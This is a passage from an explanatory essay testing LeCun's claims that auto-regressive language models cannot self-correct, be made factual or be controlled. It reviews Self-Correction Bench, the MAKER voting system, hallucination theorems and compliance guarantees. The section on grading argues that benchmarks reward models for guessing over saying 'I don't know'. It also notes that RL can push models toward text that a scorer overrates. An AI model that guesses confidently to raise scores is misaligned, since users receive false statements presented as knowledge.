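*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of what changed. Tsui planted the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then had to continue. The errors ranged from a wrong answer for 1 + 1 to real mistakes in longer mathematical solutions. If a model corrects the error only when it is in the user's message, lack of knowledge can't explain why it fails to correct the error in its own answer.

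Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text)

A blind spot of 0 per cent means that a model recovers from errors in its own text as often as from errors in someone else's, and 100 per cent means that it never recovers from its own. The average across 14 ordinary models was 64.5 per cent. The blind spot was also large in two commercial models, at 52.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

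The blind spot was small in reasoning models, and sometimes slightly negative. Ordinary models did almost as well when Tsui added "Wait" after the planted error, which shrank their average blind spot by 89.3 per cent. The table shows how often models reached the right answer after an error in their own text.

| Ordinary model and its reasoning counterpart | Ordinary | Ordinary with "Wait" | Reasoning |
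|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode off and on | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode off and on | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

So the ordinary models could already correct these errors but seldom started to. Tsui attributes this to their training data. People write polished example answers for fine-tuning, and in several widely used collections the typical answer contains no "Wait", "However" or similar word. In two collections of text generated by reasoning models, the typical example contains between 30 and 170 such words.

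Tsui tested this explanation by fine-tuning a small Llama model on only 5,306 texts from one of those collections. The blind spot shrank by 76 per cent, even on mathematics, although hardly any of the texts were mathematical. Two Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 600,000 reasoning texts improved by a similar amount. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to matter largely because it produces text that contains corrections, and other models can learn to correct themselves by ordinary next-token prediction on that text. This is good evidence for Razied's view that the problem was the training data, not auto-regression.

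These results are biased in favor of self-correction in one respect, because Tsui added "Wait" only where there was an error. Similarly, the program in the older experiments stopped only when the answer was right. The figures don't measure how often adding "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

The errors were also planted, and a model's own errors are harder to catch. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on how many of those errors the models had the knowledge to catch. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, in which case prompting them to look again would not help. The blind spot is real, but it may account for only a small part of the mistakes that models leave uncorrected in practice.

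### Erasing the mistake

Even when a model corrects a mistake, the mistake stays in its context and could still do harm through self-conditioning. In *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) built a method to delete such mistakes. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The method divides each answer into segments. After each segment, a program measures how uncertain the model was, based mainly on how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the program deletes the segment and the model writes another from the same starting point. The threshold rises with each deletion, and after a maximum number of attempts the program keeps whatever the model wrote.

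The method's gains over other reinforcement-learning methods were modest. On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, the 8-billion-parameter model was right in 44.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 41.4 per cent for the best of four other methods and 21.5 per cent for the model without this training. On AIME 2026, its lead over the best other method was half a percentage point. On AIME 2024, it solved 76.7 per cent of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 83.3 per cent for one of the other methods.

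Uncertainty is also only a rough guide to error. A model that has learned a false fact may state it with complete confidence, and the program would keep it. The program may also delete a correct step if its difficulty left the model unsure. Still, the method shows that a program can remove tokens while the model writes them one at a time, so auto-regressive generation doesn't require every token to be permanent.

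### When a checker can reject a step

Deletion is much more effective with a reliable external checker. In Lean, the proof language that Miranda proposes for measuring recovery, the checker either accepts a step or reports an error. After an error, a program can return to the last accepted step and have the model sample again. The program can include the error message in the next attempt, or leave out the failed attempt so that it can't influence the model. Tests can check software in a similar way. A calculator can also expose a mistake if it returns a different total, as can a library catalogue if it has no record of a book that the model cited.

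With a perfect checker, saving accepted work greatly reduces the number of tokens needed, as in the earlier example of checking an answer in blocks of 100 tokens. But real checkers miss some errors. Lean's checker is very strict about whether a proof is valid, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement captures the intended problem. A wrong program can pass its tests if none of them covers an input on which it fails.

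Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, work out how much such misses matter. In their model, a program retries each step until a candidate passes the check, and gives up if none passes within a fixed number of attempts. Let ρ be the chance that the checker rejects an attempt, and w the chance that an attempt is wrong but passes. The chance that an accepted step is wrong is then

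α = w / (1 − ρ)

The number of retries doesn't appear in this expression. Retrying makes it more likely that some attempt will pass, but it doesn't make an attempt that passes more likely to be correct.

Suppose a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, and a checker accepts every right step and one in ten wrong ones. About 1.1 per cent of accepted steps are then wrong. With unlimited retries, a chain of 100 steps is entirely right about 33 per cent of the time, compared with 0.003 per cent without the checker. At 1,000 steps, the chance falls to about 0.002 per cent. If no later step repairs an accepted error, the compounding-error formula still holds, but with the error rate among accepted steps in place of the model's own error rate. At most about one accepted step in 19,500 can be wrong if the model is to have a 95 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly.

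Rejecting a correct step does much less harm than accepting a wrong one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the checker rejects half of all attempts, and at most one accepted step in 5,000 is wrong. If the program allows 12 attempts per step, the chance of getting all 100 steps right is above 95.6 per cent, and the whole task takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. A strict checker is therefore usually worth having even if it often rejects correct steps, as long as each attempt takes little compute.

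The experiments by Liu and colleagues bear less on this question than their theory does. The researchers gave reasoning models pairs of mathematics problems and measured success on the second. Four DeepSeek models averaged 36.2 per cent when the prompt left out the first problem, 57.2 per cent when it included the first problem's answer, and 58.3 per cent when it also included the reasoning. This large improvement may come from the wording of the prompts rather than from reusing earlier results, because the prompts differed in their instructions and the second problem never depended on the first.

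### Voting on every step

Where there is no checker, a program can compare several attempts. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent error rate on each step, and a program takes three independent votes on every step and goes with the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least two votes are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Three votes per step reduce the error rate from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. This raises the chance of getting all 1,000 steps right from 0.004 per cent to 74 per cent, and five votes per step raise it to 99 per cent.

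*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea on a much larger scale. The task was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system, MAKER, uses a separate call to the model for each move. Each call receives the rules, the previous move and the current position of the discs, and must return the next move and the resulting position. The program carries only the winning answer forward to the next call, so every context stays short.

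MAKER keeps sampling answers to a step until one of them has k more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to the same rival, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The formula requires p to be above one half. Raising it to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of completing the whole puzzle:

| Required lead (k) | 0.1% error per vote | 1% error per vote | 10% error per vote |
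|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 35% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% | practically 0 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 99% | practically 0 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |

For any fixed lead in votes, the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps, but the lead only has to grow with the logarithm of that number to keep the chance steady. At a 1 per cent error rate, a task a hundred times as long needs a lead of about one more vote. The total computation for s steps therefore grows in proportion to s·ln s, only slightly faster than the number of steps.

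Voting works only if the steps are small. If one call had to produce ten moves, two votes would agree only if all ten moves matched, and longer sequences would match less often. Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost of running the model rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The researchers ran the full puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a long chain of thought, and required the winning answer to lead by three votes. MAKER made every move correctly. That took at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total. They chose the model by dividing each model's price by its success rate on single moves, and found that more advanced reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more for no benefit.

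### What MAKER received in advance

Every prompt gave the model a simple procedure for solving the puzzle, so it didn't have to work one out. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disc, the model was to move that disc one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that left the smallest disc alone. The researchers also chose the size of the steps and what information to pass from one to the next. They acknowledge that a short conventional program could follow the same procedure, but they wanted to test whether a language model could carry out a plan reliably.

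The result answers the compounding-error argument only for execution. It suggests that the Tower of Hanoi failures in *The Illusion of Thinking* don't mark a fixed limit on the length of task that a system built from auto-regressive models can complete. It doesn't address planning, so it doesn't show that such a system can divide an unfamiliar problem into a million easy steps.

Meyerson and colleagues made a start on this with multiplication. They had the model split each problem into simpler ones and vote on both the split and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved all the test problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with two six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but multiplication has a well-known decomposition that is taught in school, and many tasks have no such decomposition. In a legal argument or a software design, people may not even agree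 on what counts as a correct step.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) says that MAKER's voting relies on repeated random samples and not on a definite check. That is mostly right, but the program did some checking. It discarded any answer in the wrong format, and the published code also rejects a position unless each of the 20 discs appears exactly once, so an answer that lost a disc while copying the position would not be counted in the vote.

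### When the votes are wrong together

Voting removes errors that vary from one sample to the next. If something about a question leads the model to the same wrong answer almost every time, taking more samples won't correct it.

Even rare cases of this kind can largely determine whether a long task succeeds. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models voting in which a shared failure sometimes affects all the voters. Suppose that in the earlier example, where the average error rate is 1 per cent, a shared failure on one step in 1,000 makes each vote wrong 90 per cent of the time. With three votes per step, the chance of getting all 1,000 steps right falls from 74 per cent to about 30 per cent. Adding voters helps little, because the chance cannot exceed 37 per cent.

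In MAKER's full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce, especially when the program tried to repair badly formatted answers. An earlier trial on 10,000 random moves had suggested that errors were independent, because two separate runs never went wrong on the same move. But a sample of that size could easily miss a fault that affects one move in 100,000. Errors were also more common in long answers, at about 10 per cent for those over roughly 700 tokens compared with around one in 1,000 for short answers. Discarding long and badly formatted answers removed many of the shared errors.

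One move still took 18 votes. In two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model had misread the same stack, mistaking the bottom disc for the top one. The right answer eventually won, and it kept gaining when the researchers drew more samples. If the misreading had been slightly more common than the correct reading, the wrong move would probably have won the vote and ended the error-free run. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that a quirk of one wording can't affect all of them.

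Using several AI agents doesn't guarantee independence either. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) warns that agents often learned from similar text, so many of them can reach the same wrong answer by similar reasoning. Letting them talk to each other can make this worse. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), researchers read 100 debates that ended in a wrong answer and attributed 65 per cent of the failures to agents reinforcing each other's mistakes. In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared debate with plain voting on GSM8K. With nine responses each, voting got 88.2 per cent of the problems right and debate 83.0 per cent.

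GPT-4 got most of the questions about prime numbers wrong when it answered immediately, and the error rates stayed about as high when Zhang and colleagues sampled with more randomness. A majority vote over GPT-4's immediate answers would therefore usually have been wrong too.

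## Can an auto-regressive model be made factual?

Unlucky sampling alone can't explain a false answer that a model gives in almost every sample. LeCun has blamed false statements both on token-by-token generation and on the models' poor grasp of reality, and these causes call for different remedies. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a model would still make false statements if it made no slips while generating text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that it would for some kinds of fact, even if its training text contained no errors.

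### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala call a fact arbitrary if nobody could work it out from other facts. Their example is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication date of the novel *The Shining* as another example. By contrast, 572 < 120,523 is systematic, because a model that has learned how to compare numbers can check it without having seen it before.

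The theorem is about calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days when she forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala similarly call a model calibrated if the facts it generates with a given probability appear, on average, with the same probability in the kind of text it learned from.

Suppose the training data contains 100 million posts, each truthfully reporting one person's lunch, and half of them report a lunch that no other post mentions. If you removed one post at random, there would be a 50 per cent chance that its lunch appeared nowhere in the rest. A new post from the same source therefore has about a 50 per cent chance of reporting a lunch the model has never seen. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

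A calibrated model has to reproduce this pattern, so at least about half of its lunch posts will describe lunches that weren't in its training data. But nothing in that data shows which of the unseen lunches happened. With 1,000 dishes and 1,000 places to eat, each person has a million possible lunches each day and eats only one, so nearly all the model's new lunch posts will be false.

In its simplest form, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

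hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300 · (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. In the lunch example, the last two terms subtract only about a tenth of a percentage point.

A model that repeated only lunches from its training data would never be wrong, but it would mention those lunches twice as often as people do. That miscalibration of 50 percentage points reduces the bound to zero. Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than the share of facts seen once, so the bound can't be much higher in general.

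The bound is less useful for other facts. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the third term alone subtracts 82 percentage points, which usually reduces the bound to nothing. The theorem also assumes that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true, which is false when someone eats the same lunch every day. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without an assumption about how probable the unseen facts are, one correction term grows with the training data until the bound becomes uninformative.

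Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* and found the expected link between hallucination, calibration and facts seen once, but its strength varied a good deal between models and data sets. The formula is therefore better for explaining hallucination than for predicting a particular model's error rate.

It also doesn't explain invented references, one of the most notorious kinds of hallucination. In 2023, a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained invented cases. References to cases, books and articles usually appear many times in a large collection of text, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent them. They suggest that the network may not have enough capacity to store them all.

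### Generating is harder than judging

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to every kind of error. It compares generating a statement with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In its imaginary test, half the statements are valid and drawn from the training distribution, and half are picked at random from a list of E possible falsehoods.

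Any language model can take this test if someone reads its probabilities as verdicts. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and as false otherwise. If there are V valid statements, then

rate of false statements ≥ 2 · (rate of wrong verdicts) − V/E − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

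The proof starts by doubling the rate of wrong verdicts. Since each half of the test counts for half the score, this equals the share of falsehoods above the threshold plus the share of true text below it. Each falsehood above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/E, so the model generates these falsehoods at a rate at least equal to their share of the list. If the model is calibrated, it also generates statements from below the threshold as often as they occur in true text. At most V of those statements are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/E. Their total probability is therefore at most V/E, and the rest of what the model generates from below the threshold must be false.

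Suppose the birthdays of 1,000 people come up equally often, and a model has learned 800 of them. For each of the other 200, it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates, so each of those statements falls just below the threshold. The model therefore misclassifies 20 per cent of the valid statements and none of the falsehoods, which is 10 per cent of the whole test. The bound is 20 per cent minus 0.3 points for V/E, or 19.7 per cent. The model's actual rate of false statements is 19.9 per cent, because one in 365 of its guesses is correct.

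Kalai and colleagues also prove a lower bound on false answers to questions with one correct answer, where the model may say "I don't know". If 20 per cent of 100 million training examples each give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the data, a calibrated model will give a false answer at least about 18 per cent of the time. The older theorem gave no lower bound above zero in this case.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that ordinary pretraining leads to calibration. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements it rates above a certain probability threshold, scaling all their probabilities up or down would reduce its training loss. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

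Some errors are unrelated to rare facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Its input splits the word into the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of the letters don't appear individually. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out in its chain of thought and correctly counted one D. Models can also repeat misconceptions from their training data. Both theorems exclude this case by assuming error-free training data.

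### What writing one token at a time adds

Both proofs use only the probabilities the model gives to whole statements, so they apply however it produces its text. Any such distribution can be written as a product of next-token probabilities. A model that produced entire pages at once would face the same bounds if training fit it equally well to the same text. Kalai and colleagues remark that people also speak one word at a time.

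The order of writing could still matter in one way. LeCun told Fridman that a language model produces "one token after the other without planning the answer". If a model begins a sentence with "Adam Kalai was born on" and hasn't learned the date, it has no natural way to finish truthfully. An ideal model would account for this before starting the sentence, but a real network may not be able to do that much computation in time. Kalai and Vempala accept this possibility. They compare the problem to writing a book, which can be output one word at a time but usually takes many drafts.

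Token-by-token generation can add false statements, as in the snowballing errors reported in 2023, where models committed to "Yes" or "No" before reasoning. But getting rid of it wouldn't supply facts the model lacks, such as a person's birthday or what they ate for lunch.

### Why longer answers are less accurate

If errors accumulate as a model writes, its facts should become less reliable as the answer gets longer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* and investigated its cause. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. A program split each biography into individual facts and checked each one against Wikipedia and, if necessary, Google.

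In 100-word biographies, 94.5 per cent of the facts had support. The share fell to 92.2 per cent at 200 words and 90.5 per cent at about 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, the share fell from 98.1 to 96.9 per cent. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, about 89.5 per cent of the facts in the extra 400 words of the longest biographies had support, so these facts were nearly twice as likely to lack support as those in a 100-word biography.

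The researchers tested three explanations. The first was that errors cause more errors. A fact was slightly more likely to be false if the one before it was false, with a correlation of about 0.1, but they found no significant link between facts further apart. They then planted errors in the first sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had GPT-4o continue the text. The planted errors lowered accuracy in the first sentence from 97.1 to 83.0 per cent, but in the second sentence by only half a percentage point. Over the rest of the text, accuracy was slightly higher with the planted errors than without them, at 91.2 per cent compared with 90.8.

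This is good evidence against a general build-up of errors, although a wrong birth date is unusually harmless because little else in an actor's biography depends on the exact day. If the first sentence had said Ford was a surgeon, GPT-4o would have had to contradict it or invent a medical career.

Zhao and colleagues next tested whether a longer context was the cause. They asked for a section on the person's early life followed by 200 words on their career, and checked only the career section. Its accuracy was 92.5 per cent when the early-life section was 100 words long and 92.3 per cent when it was about 400. When a section on personal life came first instead, the career section's accuracy rose slightly as the first section got longer.

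The remaining explanation was that GPT-4o first produces the facts it can recall most reliably, then runs out of them. To test this, the researchers compared 400-word biographies on one topic with 400-word biographies divided equally between two. Accuracy was 86.0 per cent when each biography covered only early life or only career, and 88.3 per cent when it covered both. The other pairs of topics showed similar gains. The biographies were all the same length, so a fixed error rate per token can't explain the difference.

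Their conclusion fits the theorems well, because facts that come up late in a biography are often ones that few texts mention. One of their examples fits less well. In a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrongly stated that he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. It had dated the start of his term to February 2010 in the 100-word version, so it seems to have had a better answer available.

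Few long biographies are likely to be free of errors, even though the decline per fact looks gentle. The average biography in the planted-error experiment contained about 60 facts after its first sentence, and five or six of them were false. If each fact were equally likely to be false, independently of the others, only about 0.3 per cent of biographies would have no errors. The real share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in biographies of obscure people. LeCun's formula, applied to facts instead of tokens, estimates the chance of an error-free text fairly well, even though one error hardly affects the next.

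These figures come from a 2024 model, and the fact-checking program agreed with human judges only 89 per cent of the time, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact rates.

### Rewarding models for guessing

A model that has run out of reliable facts could stop writing or say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a simple system that answers questions using a database and a calculator, replies "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. It is badly calibrated as a model of human text, but an assistant doesn't need to reproduce how often people write particular things.

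Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. Later training can teach a model to abstain, but they think it often fails to because of how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing, and nothing by abstaining. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the other gave only partial credit.

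They propose telling the model, in the question itself, to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model is right with probability p, answering is worthwhile when

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. At a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is three points (the paper misprints it as two). At 90 per cent, it is nine.

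The table shows how much the grading can matter. The systems are invented, and each receives the same 100 questions.

| System | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | −60 |
| Abstains when unsure | 55 | 5 | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| Always answers, with search | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 60 |

The first system ranks above the cautious one on the usual score, although it makes eight times as many false statements. With search, the first system is much more accurate but still makes twice as many false statements as the cautious one. The better choice depends on the user. Someone looking for ideas may accept 10 wrong answers to get 90 right ones, while a pharmacist checking doses may prefer the cautious system.

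Kalai and colleagues argue for their explanation from the structure of the tests, and offer no experiment in which a developer changed the grading and the model hallucinated less. Three of the four work at OpenAI, which has an interest in the conclusion that hallucination is fixable. But the argument about incentives is simple arithmetic, and it applies whenever developers train or select models for their scores on such tests.

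Abstaining also requires a model to detect when it is guessing. DeepSeek-V3 did badly at this when it was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. A program could compare several such answers, treat disagreement as a sign of guessing and reply "I don't know" instead. GPT-4 also identified most of its own false claims in the snowballing experiments. Some of the information needed for abstaining is therefore available without improving the model's knowledge.

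### How accurate are models in 2026?

An accuracy score is hard to interpret without knowing the abstention rate and whether the model could search. The best scores of 2026 still suggest that some factual questions leave much more room for improvement than others. Majumdar collected the top scores on a range of tests and measured how close the leading models' scores were. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the best score was high and the leading models were still some way apart, which suggests that scores were still rising as models improved. On Natural Questions and QuAC, whose questions are more ambiguous, the leading models had similar scores, well below full marks.

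That second result doesn't establish a limit on factual knowledge. If a question has two reasonable interpretations and the test accepts only one answer, a model can lose the point without stating anything false. A top score also doesn't distinguish false answers from refusals to answer, so a model that scores 90 per cent may be wrong about anywhere from none to 10 per cent of the questions.

Majumdar offers a theoretical reason to expect progress on plain factual questions. He measures how much of the uncertainty about the right answer is resolved by the question alone, and calls this share the reliability ceiling. No model of any design can convey more information about the answer than its input supplies. For a factual question, the missing part is knowledge that someone could add to the input, so the ceiling can in principle rise to 100 per cent. For a poem, part of the uncertainty is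 a matter of taste, and no further information would remove it. The ceiling limits how much a model gets right, but the model could still avoid stating falsehoods by declining to answer.

### What search and citation checks can fix

Retrieval adds that missing knowledge. A program searches a database or the web for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the context before the model answers. This directly helps with facts that appeared once in training, because the model no longer has to store them. It also helps with facts that appeared often but that the model failed to store. Kalai and Vempala note that even a database built entirely from the training data can help.

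Checking is especially useful when there is a definite source to check against. If a model summarises a report, a program can compare each claim with the report and remove any that the report doesn't support. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for unsupported claims of this kind to persist, and OpenAI reported that in GPT-4 it had reduced them more than it had reduced errors about the world in general.

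Looking up a source in a catalogue can show that a book or court case was invented, but not whether a real one supports the model's claim. The model may cite a real case for something the judge never said. Checking that requires reading the source, which is harder. Zhao and colleagues' program gives some idea of how well this works. They compared three automatic fact-checkers with the majority verdict of three people on 786 facts from biographies.

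| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Wikipedia page | 70% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| Five Google searches per fact | 84% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| Wikipedia, then one Google search if needed | 89% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

The cheapest method often rejected true facts that weren't on the page it checked. For example, the Wikipedia page on the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't mention who directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but the film's page does. More searching didn't always help, because search results are often short extracts without enough context, and some are misleading.

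Even the best of the three checkers disagreed with people on one fact in nine. Such a checker can remove many errors from a long answer without making the whole answer reliable. If a biography contains six false facts and a checker has an independent 80 per cent chance of catching each one, it will catch all six only about 26 per cent of the time.

Search can't find a fact that nobody has published, such as what most people ate for lunch. It also doesn't change the incentive to guess, because if a search returns nothing useful and abstaining earns no credit, a guess still has the higher expected score. A web page is also unlikely to help a model that miscounts the letters in a word, although a few lines of code would.

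### Could any system never be wrong?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims to prove that any language model that learns only from examples will hallucinate on some questions, no matter how large it is or how much data it trains on. It uses diagonalisation, the method Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

Xu and colleagues make a numbered list of language models and another of every possible question. They then define the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from the one model 1 gives, the answer to question 2 differs from the one model 2 gives, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. More training doesn't help, because the list includes each stage of a model's training as a separate model.

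The result becomes stronger if the correct answer to question 100 differs from the answers of all the first 100 models, and likewise for every other number. Each model is then wrong on infinitely many questions, because it is wrong on every question from its own number onwards.

The proof assumes that a model is a computable function, meaning that a computer program that always finishes could produce its answers. It also assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer, that a computable rule determines those answers, and that the model learns the rule only from examples. Nothing in the proof refers to tokens, so it applies equally to a diffusion model, a chess program or the systems LeCun wants to build.

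"Hallucination" also has an unusually broad meaning here, since any failure to match the rule counts. For example, Xu and colleagues expect models to fail at listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 100, there are about 10³⁰ strings, so no computer could finish the list, and most people wouldn't call that failure a hallucination.

The theorem doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about things people want to know, because its rule for correct answers is designed only to contradict the models. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the example "Generate a grammatically correct sentence that you are incapable of generating", which nobody else could fulfil either. Even infinitely many errors may not matter in practice. A model that failed only on questions longer than a million characters would make infinitely many errors, but hardly anyone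 would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the theorem, in which a single set of correct answers contradicts every model, but its title also distinguishes between whether errors exist and how often they occur.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge two exceptions. A model that never answers never hallucinates, and their main theorem doesn't cover a model that receives outside knowledge about the correct answers. The second exception is narrower than it sounds, because a model with a fixed database is still a computable system, and someone could invent another rule that the model and database together would get wrong. The database still helps because people care about the actual dates of court cases, not about a rule designed to make the model fail.

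Whether LeCun is right that these models "cannot be made factual" therefore depends on what "factual" means. If a factual system must answer every possible question correctly, the claim is true, but it is equally true of any alternative he might propose. Merely avoiding false statements is too weak a standard, since a database that usually replies "I don't know" would meet it. A useful model has to answer most of what people ask with few enough errors for the purpose, and neither theorem rules that out. The acceptable error rate depends on the scale of use. With one false statement in every 10,000, about 0.6 per cent of answers containing 60 facts would have an error, so a service that gave a million such answers a day would send out about 6,000 with errors.

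## Can an auto-regressive model be made controllable?

Besides true answers, a company that runs its customer service on a language model may want output in a form that other software can read, and it will certainly want the model never to reveal one customer's details to another. Controllability is the degree to which people can make a model's output satisfy such a requirement on every input. LeCun says that auto-regressive models are not controllable, but whether he is right depends on how much failure the requirement allows.

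### Usual and guaranteed compliance

A model is usually compliant if it meets the requirement on nearly all the inputs it is likely to receive. If D is the distribution of those inputs and ε is the failure rate that the developer will accept, then

P(output meets the requirement, for an input drawn from D) ≥ 1 − ε

A model is guaranteed compliant if it gives zero probability, on every possible input, to every output that breaks the requirement.

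Testing can establish usual compliance. If 10,000 prompts drawn at random from D produce no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate on D is below about 0.03 per cent. We learn little from the test about rare prompts, and even less about prompts chosen because they cause failures, since those aren't drawn from D.

Plain sampling can't guarantee that a model follows a rule, because every token has some probability, and so does every text that breaks the rule. If LeCun means that the network alone can't guarantee compliance, he is right. But developers can add a program that sets some of those probabilities to zero.

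### The argument from coverage

LeCun's main argument about control is that fine-tuning covers only some of the prompts a model could receive. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described how developers collect the questions people ask and fine-tune a model to answer them well. Because people tend to ask similar things, he thought this might cover "80% or whatever" of the questions. The rest form a long tail of rare requests, and that tail doesn't include all the prompts that nobody has written yet.

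Almost all possible prompts are missing from a model's training, but that alone doesn't show that the model will misbehave on them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and a trillion training examples would cover one in 10⁸⁸ of them. Yet networks learn to read handwritten digits from tens of thousands of images, although there are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. LeCun allows for generalisation, since he expects a model to behave properly on prompts "similar" to those in its training. His argument therefore depends on how far that similarity extends, which can't be determined by counting untrained prompts.

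Fridman asked what fraction of the prompts people are likely to write would break the system. LeCun didn't give a fraction, but returned to the long tail and concluded that a fine-tuned model ends up as a "giant lookup table". That seems too strong. A lookup table fails on every question it hasn't stored, whereas the small Llama model in Tsui's experiment became much better at correcting mathematical errors after fine-tuning on texts that rarely involved mathematics.

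If a model only needs to comply usually, the size of the tail and the failure rate inside it both matter. If 20 per cent of questions fall in the tail and the model fails on 5 per cent of those, these failures affect one question in a hundred. Better generalisation would reduce that rate. But a single bad prompt is enough to break a guarantee of compliance. LeCun's argument is strong here, because good behaviour on a set of examples can't prove anything about inputs unlike all of them.

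However, the argument doesn't depend on the model writing one token at a time. A network that produced a whole page at once would also have trained on a tiny share of its possible inputs, and so would a guardrail objective if engineers trained it on examples. LeCun comes close to acknowledging this in his Harvard slides, where he says language models are bad at "behaving properly" because they mimic their training data. The argument is a good reason not to rely on learning alone for a guarantee, whatever the architecture.

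### Reweighting answers by reward

The usual way to make a model compliant is reinforcement learning. Training for reward alone can push the model towards strange text that the scoring procedure happens to overrate, so developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The quantity to maximise is then

average reward − β · D(new model ‖ original model)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the size of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the distribution that maximises it:

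p_new(x) = p_original(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

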